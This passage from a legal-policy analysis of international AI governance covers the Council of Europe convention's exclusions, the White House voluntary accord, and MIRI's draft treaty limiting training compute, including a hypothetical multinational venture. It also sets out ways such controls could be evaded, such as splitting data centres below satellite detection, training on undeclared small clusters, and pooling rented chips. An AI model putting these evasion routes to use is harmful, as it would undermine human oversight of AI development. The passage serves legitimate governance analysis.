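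Paragraph 1(b) deals with all other private actors. Each party must address the risks of private AI in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to these actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time. The convention does not define an appropriate measure, so a party could pass a strict law, or it could publish guidance for companies and argue that this was enough.

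The remaining paragraphs take things out:

- **National security (paragraph 2).** A party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.
- **Research (paragraph 3).** The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or something similar could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
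- **Defence (paragraph 4).** Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.

The research exclusion matters most for advanced AI. A developer can spend a year and billions of dollars on a training run before anyone outside uses the model, and the convention would normally require nothing of the developer during that time. Two weak provisions still apply. Article 13 calls on parties to enable supervised environments for testing, and Article 25 has them exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about risks, including those found in research.

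It is also unclear when a system becomes "available for use". A laboratory might keep a model from the public but let its own engineers use it every day to write software. On one reading, the model is in use and the exclusion has ended. On another, the laboratory has not made it available to anyone and is still doing research.

### A ministry and a company build a model together

Suppose that Norway has ratified the convention and that it is in force. Norway's welfare ministry and an American company develop a model that assesses claims for disability benefits. The duty changes as the project moves along:

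| Stage | Does Norway have to apply the convention? |
|---|---|
| The partners train the model in a closed laboratory | Normally not, because of the research exclusion |
| They test it on live claims, and the results affect payments | Yes, because the test could interfere with people's rights |
| The ministry uses it to decide claims | Yes, in full |
| The company runs it for the ministry under contract | Yes, in full |
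| The company sells a version to private insurers | Yes, but in the way Norway chose in its declaration |
| The armed forces adapt it to plan operations | No |

Once the duty applies in full, Norway would need measures to identify and reduce the system's risks and, where appropriate, to require testing before first use. It would also need to ensure that claimants significantly affected by the system have enough information to contest the decision and somewhere to complain. The company's nationality makes no difference because it is working for a Norwegian authority.

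The conclusion in the first row may not hold if the partners train the model on real medical files, because the claimants could argue that this training is a "similar activity" to testing and already interferes with their privacy. Even if they lost that argument, data protection law would still apply, because Article 21 preserves their rights under other treaties and national laws.

### A private laboratory in several countries

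Suppose a Norwegian company and a private Emirati fund jointly own a laboratory with no government customers. Its engineers work in Oslo, its chips are in Abu Dhabi, and its customers are banks in Germany.

The convention normally requires nothing of any of the three governments while the laboratory trains its model, however large the training run is. This would still be true if the United Arab Emirates were a party.

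When the laboratory starts selling to German banks, it falls under the EU's declaration. The EU has promised to use its existing AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Under this wording, it doesn't matter where the chips are or what nationality the owners have. A venture that moved its headquarters, as Manus did, would still be covered as long as it sold to Europeans.

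Norway's declaration is broader. It applies the same chapters to the "activities of private actors" without mentioning a market, so Norway would also have to deal with harmful work done in Oslo for customers elsewhere. The partners could avoid much of this by moving the engineers to Abu Dhabi and selling only outside Europe. Norway could still regulate the Norwegian parent company, but the Emirati government would have no duty to help.

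The outcome would be harder to predict if the partner were Ukrainian instead of Norwegian, because Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. It also excluded Russian-occupied territory until it regains control, since it could not enforce any duty on a data centre there.

In all these cases the duty falls on the government, and only national law binds the laboratory. Parties must set up independent oversight bodies at home and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations, but the final provisions published by the Council of Europe give it no inspectors and no power to punish. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, so none can take another to court under the convention without the other's agreement. A party can leave on roughly three months'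 notice.

### Why companies got a separate clause

Work on a treaty began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether one was feasible. A second committee drafted the text from 2022, with 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry taking part. According to press reports from the last months of the talks, the United States wanted the convention to cover public bodies, with each state free to opt in for companies. Several other non-EU governments leaned the same way. The European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. Under the compromise in paragraph 1(b), every party must address private AI, but each party chooses whether to apply the convention's detailed duties to companies.

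In early 2024, dozens of civil society groups urged the negotiators not to exempt companies or national security. When the convention opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had taken part in the drafting, told Reuters that the negotiators had watered it down. She objected in particular to the weaker scrutiny of companies compared with public bodies. The convention does provide for weaker scrutiny of companies, so a government can have quite different obligations to a person refused a loan by a bank's AI system and a person refused a benefit by a ministry's, even though the first may be no better off than the second.

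The Council of Europe defended the choice as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. Supporters can also point out that the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel all signed. Because the convention allows no reservations except one for federal states, a government that could not accept direct duties for its companies would have had to stay out if it had not been given the choice.

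So far the flexibility has produced signatures from those five countries but no ratifications. None of them appears in the Dutch register with a declaration on private actors, though they can wait until ratification to make one. Two of the three declarations on record apply the full chapters to companies. The EU and Norway would probably have accepted a stricter text, while the countries for which the negotiators softened it have yet to ratify the softer version. This could change, and the United States might not have signed a stricter text. But a US signature without ratification gives people harmed by private AI nothing to rely on.

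The EU's declaration also adds less than it appears to, because the AI Act already applied to companies in the EU and has rules for general-purpose models that the convention lacks. Other parties probably could not insist that the EU keep those rules, since the convention doesn't require them.

### Promises that companies sign themselves

The United States has meanwhile sought commitments directly from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super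 Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, though it leaves room for later laws.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

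These promises cover some of what the convention leaves out. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access can happen during testing, long before a model's release, when the research exclusion may still apply. The accord has also moved faster than the convention. The companies had deadlines within ten weeks of signing, whereas the convention is still awaiting ratifications after more than two years. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

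The accord is weaker on joint ventures. Only six companies signed it, and they do not include Microsoft or G42, which are partners in Abu Dhabi. The December commitments also concern each signatory's own team, auditor and board. If OpenAI owned 30% of a laboratory with a separate board, it is far from clear that OpenAI's auditor would have to examine the laboratory or that the other owners would allow it.

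Britain wants a broader agreement. It will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027 and hopes the group will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check developers' work; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

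The announcement doesn't say whether the compact would be a treaty. G20 agreements are normally political statements, which governments can ignore without breaking international law. But the G20 includes China, which had no part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both China and the United States. That seems right for any rule about the largest models, though the need to satisfy both countries will probably keep the text general.

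### What a company's signature is worth

A company that signs a pledge has made the promise itself, so no government has to pass an implementing law first, and nobody has to work out whether the company's conduct counts as a state's. The promise can also cover the company's staff and data centres in every country, including those that would never join a treaty.

Voluntary pledges are weak because no general rule of law requires a company to keep one, and they do not bind companies that never signed. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can demand that it stop and make good the damage. If a company abandoned the White House accord, it would disappoint the president and perhaps its customers, but Norway or Japan would have no claim against it. National law may help in particular cases, for example if investors lost money by relying on a false statement about safety.

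Governments can make a pledge easier to enforce by writing it into a contract or licence. The United States could make outside audits a condition of its chip exports, much as it attached security and reporting requirements to G42's purchases in 2025. States can also let companies sign a binding agreement linked to a treaty, as they did with Intelsat's Operating Agreement. A telephone company that broke that agreement's rules could lose its rights in the venture, and the threat worked because the companies wanted to use the satellites. An AI treaty would need to offer companies something they wanted as much, such as access to a shared data centre, which could be withdrawn if they broke the rules.

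## A draft treaty against superintelligence: its rules on assistance and on non-parties

The Council of Europe's convention does not restrict large training runs, but a draft agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 would ban them. MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, thinks that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably be a catastrophe for everyone. No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. But its clauses on chips, money and staff that cross borders are detailed enough for a lawyer to check how they would affect a joint venture.

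### A council of two and a limit on training

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until AI development no longer risked catastrophe, which could take decades.

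The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they would be its first members and perhaps its only ones. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. An earlier version gave more power to a single international authority, but the November text leaves most of the checking to the two governments' own inspectors and intelligence services.

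| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training with more than 10²² FLOP | The member state reports it first, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Training with less than that | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents | The cluster must be in a declared data centre, open to monitoring |

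An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

These limits are strict. The highest is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the American outbound investment rule forbids investment in Chinese models, and a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives algorithmic progress as one reason for caution, since better methods get more out of the same computation.

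The drafters chose 16 chips so that nobody could easily reach the upper limit on undeclared hardware. Their arithmetic runs as follows:

1. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, or 2 × 10¹⁵.
2. Sixteen of them perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁶.
3. If a training run achieves half of that speed, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, it performs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
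4. It reaches 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
5. It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred times as long, which is two years.

The same chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Someone with half a million dollars of undeclared hardware could therefore download a powerful model and train it further than the draft allows. The limit on clusters is much more effective at preventing the training of new models than the improvement of existing ones.

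Sixteen H100s are also far fewer than the roughly 760 that a Chinese company can rent abroad under the American remote-access rule. A university with a well-funded AI laboratory might have to declare its machines.

### When one partner's country has not joined

Article IV forbids each member to exceed the training limits or to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Because this second obligation is a duty to prevent, establishing a breach would not require attributing a company's training run to its government.

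Article IV's requirements are less clear if the venture is abroad. Suppose an American company owns 40% of a laboratory that is registered and located in a non-party. The United States could order the company to sell its stake, but Article IV does not plainly oblige the government to do so, because the shareholder is not training the model.

Article VI would put more pressure on that laboratory. Transfers of AI chips within and between member states would have a presumption of approval, while transfers to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State" would have a presumption of denial. The technical body would decide, subject to an American or Chinese veto, whereas in the missile regime each exporting government decides. The laboratory would probably get no new chips, even from its own shareholder.

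The rules in Article VI depend on where the recipient is, regardless of who owns it. A fund from a non-party could buy half of a data centre in Texas, and chips going there would still have the presumption of approval. Article I, however, does restrict ownership, letting "only Parties" own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read literally, that would also exclude every private company, because only states can be parties. The drafters presumably meant to allow owners supervised by a party, but they would have to decide whether a company half owned by a non-party's investors qualifies.

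The draft also bars members from selling other advanced chips to non-parties without the technical body's authorisation. Its definition of these chips is broad enough to cover the processors in most modern phones and laptops, so a country that stayed out might struggle to buy ordinary electronics. That would greatly increase the pressure to join, but it would also make the rule much harder to adopt over the objections of companies that sell these products.

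Under Article I, each member also "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent superintelligence in non-parties. MIRI points out that this does not oblige anyone to enforce the ban on outsiders. But a member would not be allowed to impede another member's sanctions on a foreign laboratory, even if its own companies had invested there.

The November text mostly uses the present tense, whereas Article I of an earlier version, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out what each party "shall" do. Treaty lawyers usually take "shall" as a sign that states meant to bind themselves, so a government that wanted to escape a duty could argue that the November wording only describes a policy.

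A member can become a non-party by withdrawing, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. This is much tougher than the three months' notice in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign partners in a data centre there would also lose their machines, and the article provides no compensation for them.

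### The list of forbidden help

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. Under paragraph 4, members must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The paragraph lists funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and "facilitating collaboration".

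The draft treaty's ban on assistance covers most of what partners in a joint venture do for each other. It is broader than the ban on assistance in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it covers help to private laboratories as well as to states. It also applies whether or not the helper knew what the recipient was doing.

But paragraph 4 covers only research, and Article IV doesn't ban helping with training. If a member's sovereign wealth fund paid for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a non-party, using published methods, the run would be ten times over the limit but might involve no banned research. The other members would have to rely on Article I, which requires each party not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). They would have a decent argument, since under the draft, unauthorised development above the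 limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. It would be simpler to add training runs to the list in paragraph 4.

### A company, an employee and chips in three countries

The drafters wrote paragraph 4 partly for projects split between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. They want each state to be clearly responsible for stopping the part of a project that happens under its authority.

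In one hypothetical case, a company in Singapore has an employee in Canada who does banned research using chips in a private data centre in Norway. All three states have joined the treaty.

| State | What happens there | Must the state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The company pays for the research and directs it | Yes, because a company that works through an employee is doing the research itself |
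| Canada | The employee designs and runs the experiments | Yes, if "entity" includes an individual |
| Norway | A data-centre operator rents out the chips | Probably, but paragraph 4 alone does not require it |

Paragraph 4 does not cover the hosting in Norway, because it binds "Parties to the Agreement", which are states, and the Norwegian state is not hosting anything. Paragraph 3 requires each member to stop banned research by entities within its jurisdiction, but the data-centre operator is only renting out machines. Norway's duty has to come from the general words of Article I again, or from Article VII, under which members accept constant checks on how large clusters are used. Those checks would not apply if the operator's whole cluster had no more capacity than 16 H100s.

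The same problem arises with investors. If a Canadian pension fund bought shares in the Singaporean company, it would be funding banned research without taking part in it. Canada would break paragraph 4 if the fund's conduct counted as the state's, but the paragraph doesn't require Canada to stop a private fund from buying the shares.

If only Singapore has joined the treaty, it must still stop the company, which would end this project. But the company could move its headquarters to Canada, as Manus moved to Singapore, and none of the three states would then have a duty to act.

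### Whether the ban follows people abroad

On 25 November 2025 MIRI published a post on the dangers from non-parties. MIRI writes that the duties not to assist "travel with people and organizations", and claims that paragraph 4 makes it unlawful for "Parties and their persons" to support banned research anywhere.

The articles do not go that far. Paragraph 4 does not include the words "persons" or "anywhere", and paragraph 3 applies only within each member's jurisdiction. A state can have jurisdiction over its citizens abroad, so a member could prosecute a researcher who joined a laboratory in a non-party. Another member could interpret its jurisdiction as covering only its territory, and the others would have little basis in the text for objecting.

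The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to write the stronger rule. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, has separate provisions for territory and nationality. Each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids a state to do. It must also extend its criminal law to such acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". The territorial rule would close the gap in Norway. If paragraph 4 forbids a state to host banned research, and every state must hold companies on its territory to the same prohibitions, the operator may not host it either.

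Countries take a long time to put even a clear treaty duty into national law. The *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), by the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, shows that 28 years after the convention took effect, 132 of its 193 members had reported criminal laws that reach their citizens abroad, and nine more had reported partial ones. The total had risen by only ten since 2013. Of the remaining 52 members, 27 had no implementing law on record at all. If countries implemented an AI treaty this slowly, a researcher could find many that would not prosecute.

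A rule based on citizenship would also suit AI less well than chemical weapons, because many researchers at American laboratories are not American. If an Indian citizen left California to work in a country outside the treaty, the United States could not prosecute them on the basis of nationality, and India would have no duty to prosecute unless it had joined the treaty. The chemical weapons rule also does not cover companies abroad. An AI treaty would need to cover foreign subsidiaries controlled by a member's companies, and it could require anyone, regardless of citizenship, to get permission before taking certain knowledge out of a member state.

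### Renting a member's chips from outside

The notes on If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that the draft treaty's restrictions on selling chips would not stop non-parties from renting chips in member states and using them over a network, but say that inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. The notes mention a ban on remote access, or even on using members' AI models, as a possible further step.

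Inspecting how rented chips are used is a reasonable safeguard for large training runs. The American remote-access rule depends on who the customer is, which a front company can hide. Inspectors under the draft would check what the chips were doing, so a false name would not help. Letting outsiders rent chips might be safer than refusing them, because refusal would give them more reason to build data centres that nobody inspects.

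Article IV requires a member to report training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This arguably excludes a customer in a non-party state, even if the chips are in the member country. The article should instead refer to any training run on the member's territory.

Small rentals are a harder problem. A customer could rent 15 chips from each of many small suppliers, none with a cluster large enough to declare, and link the chips together. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, but no supplier would see all of it. Distributed training is normally less efficient, so the draft restricts research into improving it. In April 2026 MIRI examined whether covert training of this kind could undermine an agreement.

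Inspectors would also find it harder to judge how finished models are being used than to spot a large training run. Scher and colleagues were not very worried about this in August 2025, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could do much to help build superintelligence. That judgement no longer holds up well, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. An outsider who rented chips only to run existing models might get a lot of useful research from them.

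### Taiwan

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so the agreement could hardly work without Taiwan. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would have a veto on the Executive Council, so China is very unlikely to let Taiwan sign as a state.

Taiwan has declared that it considers itself bound by the principles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections of its factories.

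The nuclear arrangement depends on an international agency, while the draft gives the United States and China a much larger role. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in person. Taiwan's government would have good reason to fear Chinese officials in its data centres and chip factories. It might accept them only with American guarantees, and China would object to those. The technical body could send staff of other nationalities, but the draft would have to exempt Taiwan from the rule requiring Chinese approval.

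The negotiators would also need to settle Taiwan's position before the agreement took effect. Without a special arrangement, Taiwan would be outside the agreement from the first day, and the presumption of denial would apply to chips going there. Dutch chipmaking machines going to Taiwan would need a licence that China could veto. Members would also have no promise from Taiwan about where TSMC's chips went.

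### Racing ahead outside the agreement

Critics of the draft worry that careful countries would stop while reckless ones carried on. MIRI takes this seriously and adds that some governments might refuse to join for fear of losing their lead. It mainly replies that outsiders would lack the necessary chips. American companies design most of them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also have access to shared computing power, while outsiders could be banned from selling AI services to members.

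This reply is convincing if China joins. If it doesn't, the agreement would leave out a country with its own chip designers and a growing supply chain. The reply also depends on large chip owners joining early, as MIRI acknowledges. Denying new chips to the United Arab Emirates would at first do little about the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

Better algorithms could also weaken the restriction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times what 16 H100s can do in a year. At that rate, after about 20 months of further research, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in a year. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the requirement might fall by a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the 20 months to about five. Matching an old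 model is much easier than building superintelligence, but at these rates it would be hard to rely on chip controls for decades unless research slows everywhere.

### Secret laboratories

A member government might secretly move its research to a friendly non-member country. The drafters therefore propose monitoring people as well as machines. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

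These measures might well expose a large project, since somebody in it would probably have doubts. Inspections would help less. A challenge inspection, which lets inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, requires the cooperation of the country where the site is, and a non-party has not agreed to admit inspectors. Even among parties, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each could still spy on the other.

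### Teaching and publishing

Paragraph 4 could also deter people from lawful work. A professor who lectures on efficient training might not know whether the lecture is prohibited, and the technical body could change what is prohibited. The consequences could differ oddly between public and private universities, because a state is more likely to be directly responsible for a lecture at a public one.

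The ban is narrower in the November text than in the first draft. *Article VIII* of the first draft, from If Anyone Builds It, restricted any improvement to frontier model methods that made them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November text covers only work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and expressly permits research for uses such as medicine and climate modelling. It still restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, a restriction that would affect much of the semiconductor industry.

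Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think that limits on computation would fail without such restrictions. Some people who share their fear of superintelligence object that a ban would slow the research that might make AI safe, since much of it involves experiments on capable models. The technical body could authorise such experiments, but researchers would need permission from two rival governments, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

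American courts might also object. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government can treat such information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. A law against publishing AI research would raise the same free speech question, and the United States could be bound by a treaty duty that its courts would not let it carry out.

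### Force against a state that never signed

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would let any member use "Protective Actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including one in a non-party state. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The article bases them on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

Self-defence is a weak legal basis for striking a non-party to stop a training run. The Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but a training run that might produce something dangerous months later falls far short of that standard. The draft would have members promise not to treat each other's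 strikes as aggression, but members cannot give up a non-party's rights on its behalf, and the Charter prevails over other treaties.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that states sometimes attack another country's nuclear programme, but they do not make such attacks lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

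The drafters reply that governments that understood the danger would act whatever the treaty's terms, and that open rules would deter reckless projects and restrain the response to them. A member would have to treat force as a last resort, limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat had ended. David Abecassis, one of the four authors, has since compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals. The comparison explains why the United States and China might cooperate, but an alliance has no wider right of self-defence than its members have.

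The restraints are also weaker than they look. A member could strike without asking the Executive Council first. The Council would review the strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The Security Council offers a sounder legal route. It can authorise force or order sanctions against a state that has not joined an AI treaty, because members of the United Nations have already agreed to carry out its decisions. The United States and China have permanent seats, so an agreement between them would remove two of the five potential vetoes. The draft treaty mentions an appeal to the Security Council only as one of the steps to try before using force.

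Joint ownership would complicate any strike. If an American company owned part of a laboratory in a non-party and China destroyed the laboratory under Article XII, the United States would have promised not to retaliate, as long as the strike met the article's conditions. The two governments would probably disagree about whether the strike had met them.

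## One AI venture tested against each set of rules

Suppose that four partners train one large AI model together:

- A company from state A owns 60% of the venture and designs the model.
- A fund that belongs to the government of state B owns the other 40%.
- A private operator in state C runs the data centre, and the venture has its registered office there.
- An engineering firm in state D has staff who run the training over a network from home.

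A and C have joined an AI treaty, but B and D have not. The data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which fall under A's export law. If the chips achieve 40% of their top speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each of the four partners then receives a copy of the weights.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four set a limit on training. Two of those would ban a run of this size, and the other two would allow it with a licence. The tests below use a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP wherever a rule needs one.

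### What A and C would owe

B and D have no obligations under any of these rules unless they agree to them. Article 16, the general rule on assistance between states, doesn't make A or C responsible for assisting B or D, because those states have made no promise that A or C could help them break.

Chip licences give A the most immediate control. A can refuse to send the chips to C, or make the operator promise to screen everyone who uses them. If A copied the American remote-access rule and D were on its list of restricted countries, the data centre might need a licence, since 10,000 H100s have about 13 times the rule's threshold for processing power. It is less clear how the rule would treat engineers who run a job for the venture but rent nothing themselves. But A would be applying its own law, so C could not complain if A approved everything.

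Investment review works similarly. C can examine the fund's 40% stake, and A can restrict what its company invests in abroad. Either government could forbid the deal or order the partners to undo it, as China did with Manus. If the order came after training, however, four copies of the weights would remain where they were.

Under a joint committee like Urenco's, A and C could each veto the fund's stake, the engineers' access and the transfer of any copy of the weights. B and D could accept the same conditions in a separate agreement, as the United States did for its Urenco plant. If they refused, the committee would have to keep the weights away from them, and it could do little about an engineer in D who had already taken a copy.

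Under a two-tier agreement like Intelsat's, the company and the operator would sign and take on duties of their own, and they could lose their share of the venture if they broke them. The fund and the engineering firm could not sign, because only a member state can nominate a signatory. An ordinary contract could bind them, but no government would have to step in if they broke it.

Under the space-law rule, A would have to license and supervise its company, and C would have to do the same for the data centre. If the treaty also made A and C jointly liable and the model caused damage, a victim could demand the full sum from either. A and C could ask B to contribute the fund's 40%, but B could refuse.

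Rules like the missile regime's would restrict transfers of the trained model but not the training itself. A and C would normally refuse to export a model above the limit, so C should not let B or D have the weights. The partners could avoid this restriction by stopping training just below 10²⁵ FLOP, much as the BrahMos missile's range stayed just under 300 km.

The Council of Europe's convention would require almost nothing at this stage, because closed training counts as research. The fund is a public body, but its state is not a party to the convention, so the fund's involvement does not make the project public work.

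Only an assistance clause would clearly stop the training run, and only if it covers training as well as research and requires members to control their companies. State A would then have to stop its company from designing the model, and State C would have to stop the operator from hosting it.

| Rule | What A owes | What C owes | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Nothing to other states, but it can refuse the chips | Nothing, though its operator must meet A's conditions | The weights, and chips from other suppliers |
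| Investment review | Nothing to other states, but it can restrict its company | Nothing to other states, but it can block the fund | Copies and know-how already handed over |
| Joint committee | No outsider or export without C's consent | No outsider or export without A's consent | A leak in B or D |
| Two-tier agreement | A replacement if its company is expelled | A replacement if its operator is expelled | The fund and the engineering firm |
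| State responsibility for private acts | Supervision of the company, and damages | Supervision of the data centre, and damages | B's share of the bill, and harm that nobody can trace |
| Threshold for exports | A political promise to refuse most exports | The same | Any model just below the limit, and training itself |
| Convention on public work | Almost nothing during training | Almost nothing during training | The whole run |
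| Assistance clause with a duty to prevent | A ban on its company's part | A ban on hosting | A new run that B and D carry out alone |

The last entry in the table is the most worrying. B has money and D has engineers, so the treaty's success depends on whether they can get chips elsewhere.

### Changing one fact at a time

If B joins the treaty, most of the rules work better. B must control its fund, the fund can sign a two-tier agreement, and B can no longer refuse its share of the damages. The joint committee gains a third veto, which will slow it down. Restrictions that apply only to outsiders no longer keep the weights from B, and even a threshold that formally applies to everyone may loosen in practice, as the missile regime's did after India joined. D is still outside the treaty, so the engineers remain a problem.

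Moving the data centre to B weakens the treaty most. C loses its power to inspect the machines, license the site and review the investment, and it has no operator left to supervise. A still controls its own company and can refuse permission to move the chips, so it can still enforce the assistance clause against the company, but it has to do so alone. If B finds another chip supplier and hires the company's staff, no party to the treaty can reliably control the project.

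Replacing the fund with a private investor from B matters less than one might expect, because B is outside the treaty and has no duty that the fund's conduct could break. It does weaken an assistance clause that copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bans only help to states. A private investor may also be harder to identify, and a chip licence or investment review is not much use if the named investor is a front for someone else. If B had joined, the treaty would need to give B a duty to prevent the investor's conduct, because that conduct would not normally count as B's own.

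If the partners publish the weights, every rule that depends on controlling copies fails at once. An export threshold no longer keeps the model from anyone, the joint committee can no longer control who has the weights, and undoing the investment would not bring them back under control. Rules that could have stopped the training are still useful, but only for the next model.

Publication also makes the limit on training easier to evade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For this model, 1% would be 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the venture's data centre could perform in one day. MIRI's draft treaty would allow 16 undeclared chips, which could do the same work in about 20 months if they also ran at 40% of top speed.

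### Finding the owners, the users and the copies

All of these results assume that A and C know the facts, which in a real venture they would have to discover.

Inspectors would first want to know who owns the venture, including anyone behind the fund or a private investor. Cloud companies can ask customers to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a business. Ansari rates such checks as a near-term option, though a customer that one provider turns away can try another. Only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks by computing providers, and only one restricts non-parties' access to cloud computing.

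It is easier to find out who owns chips than who owns a company. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred ventures of this size. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

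Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The invented venture would draw about 10 megawatts, which is near the limit of this method. If the partners split it into ten sites of 1,000 chips, each would have cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips would fit in a shipping container. These figures come from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government that wanted to hide 10,000 chips might well succeed.

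A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. According to Ansari, a network of several dozen such servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could confirm that the venture's chips were still in C and had not gone to B.

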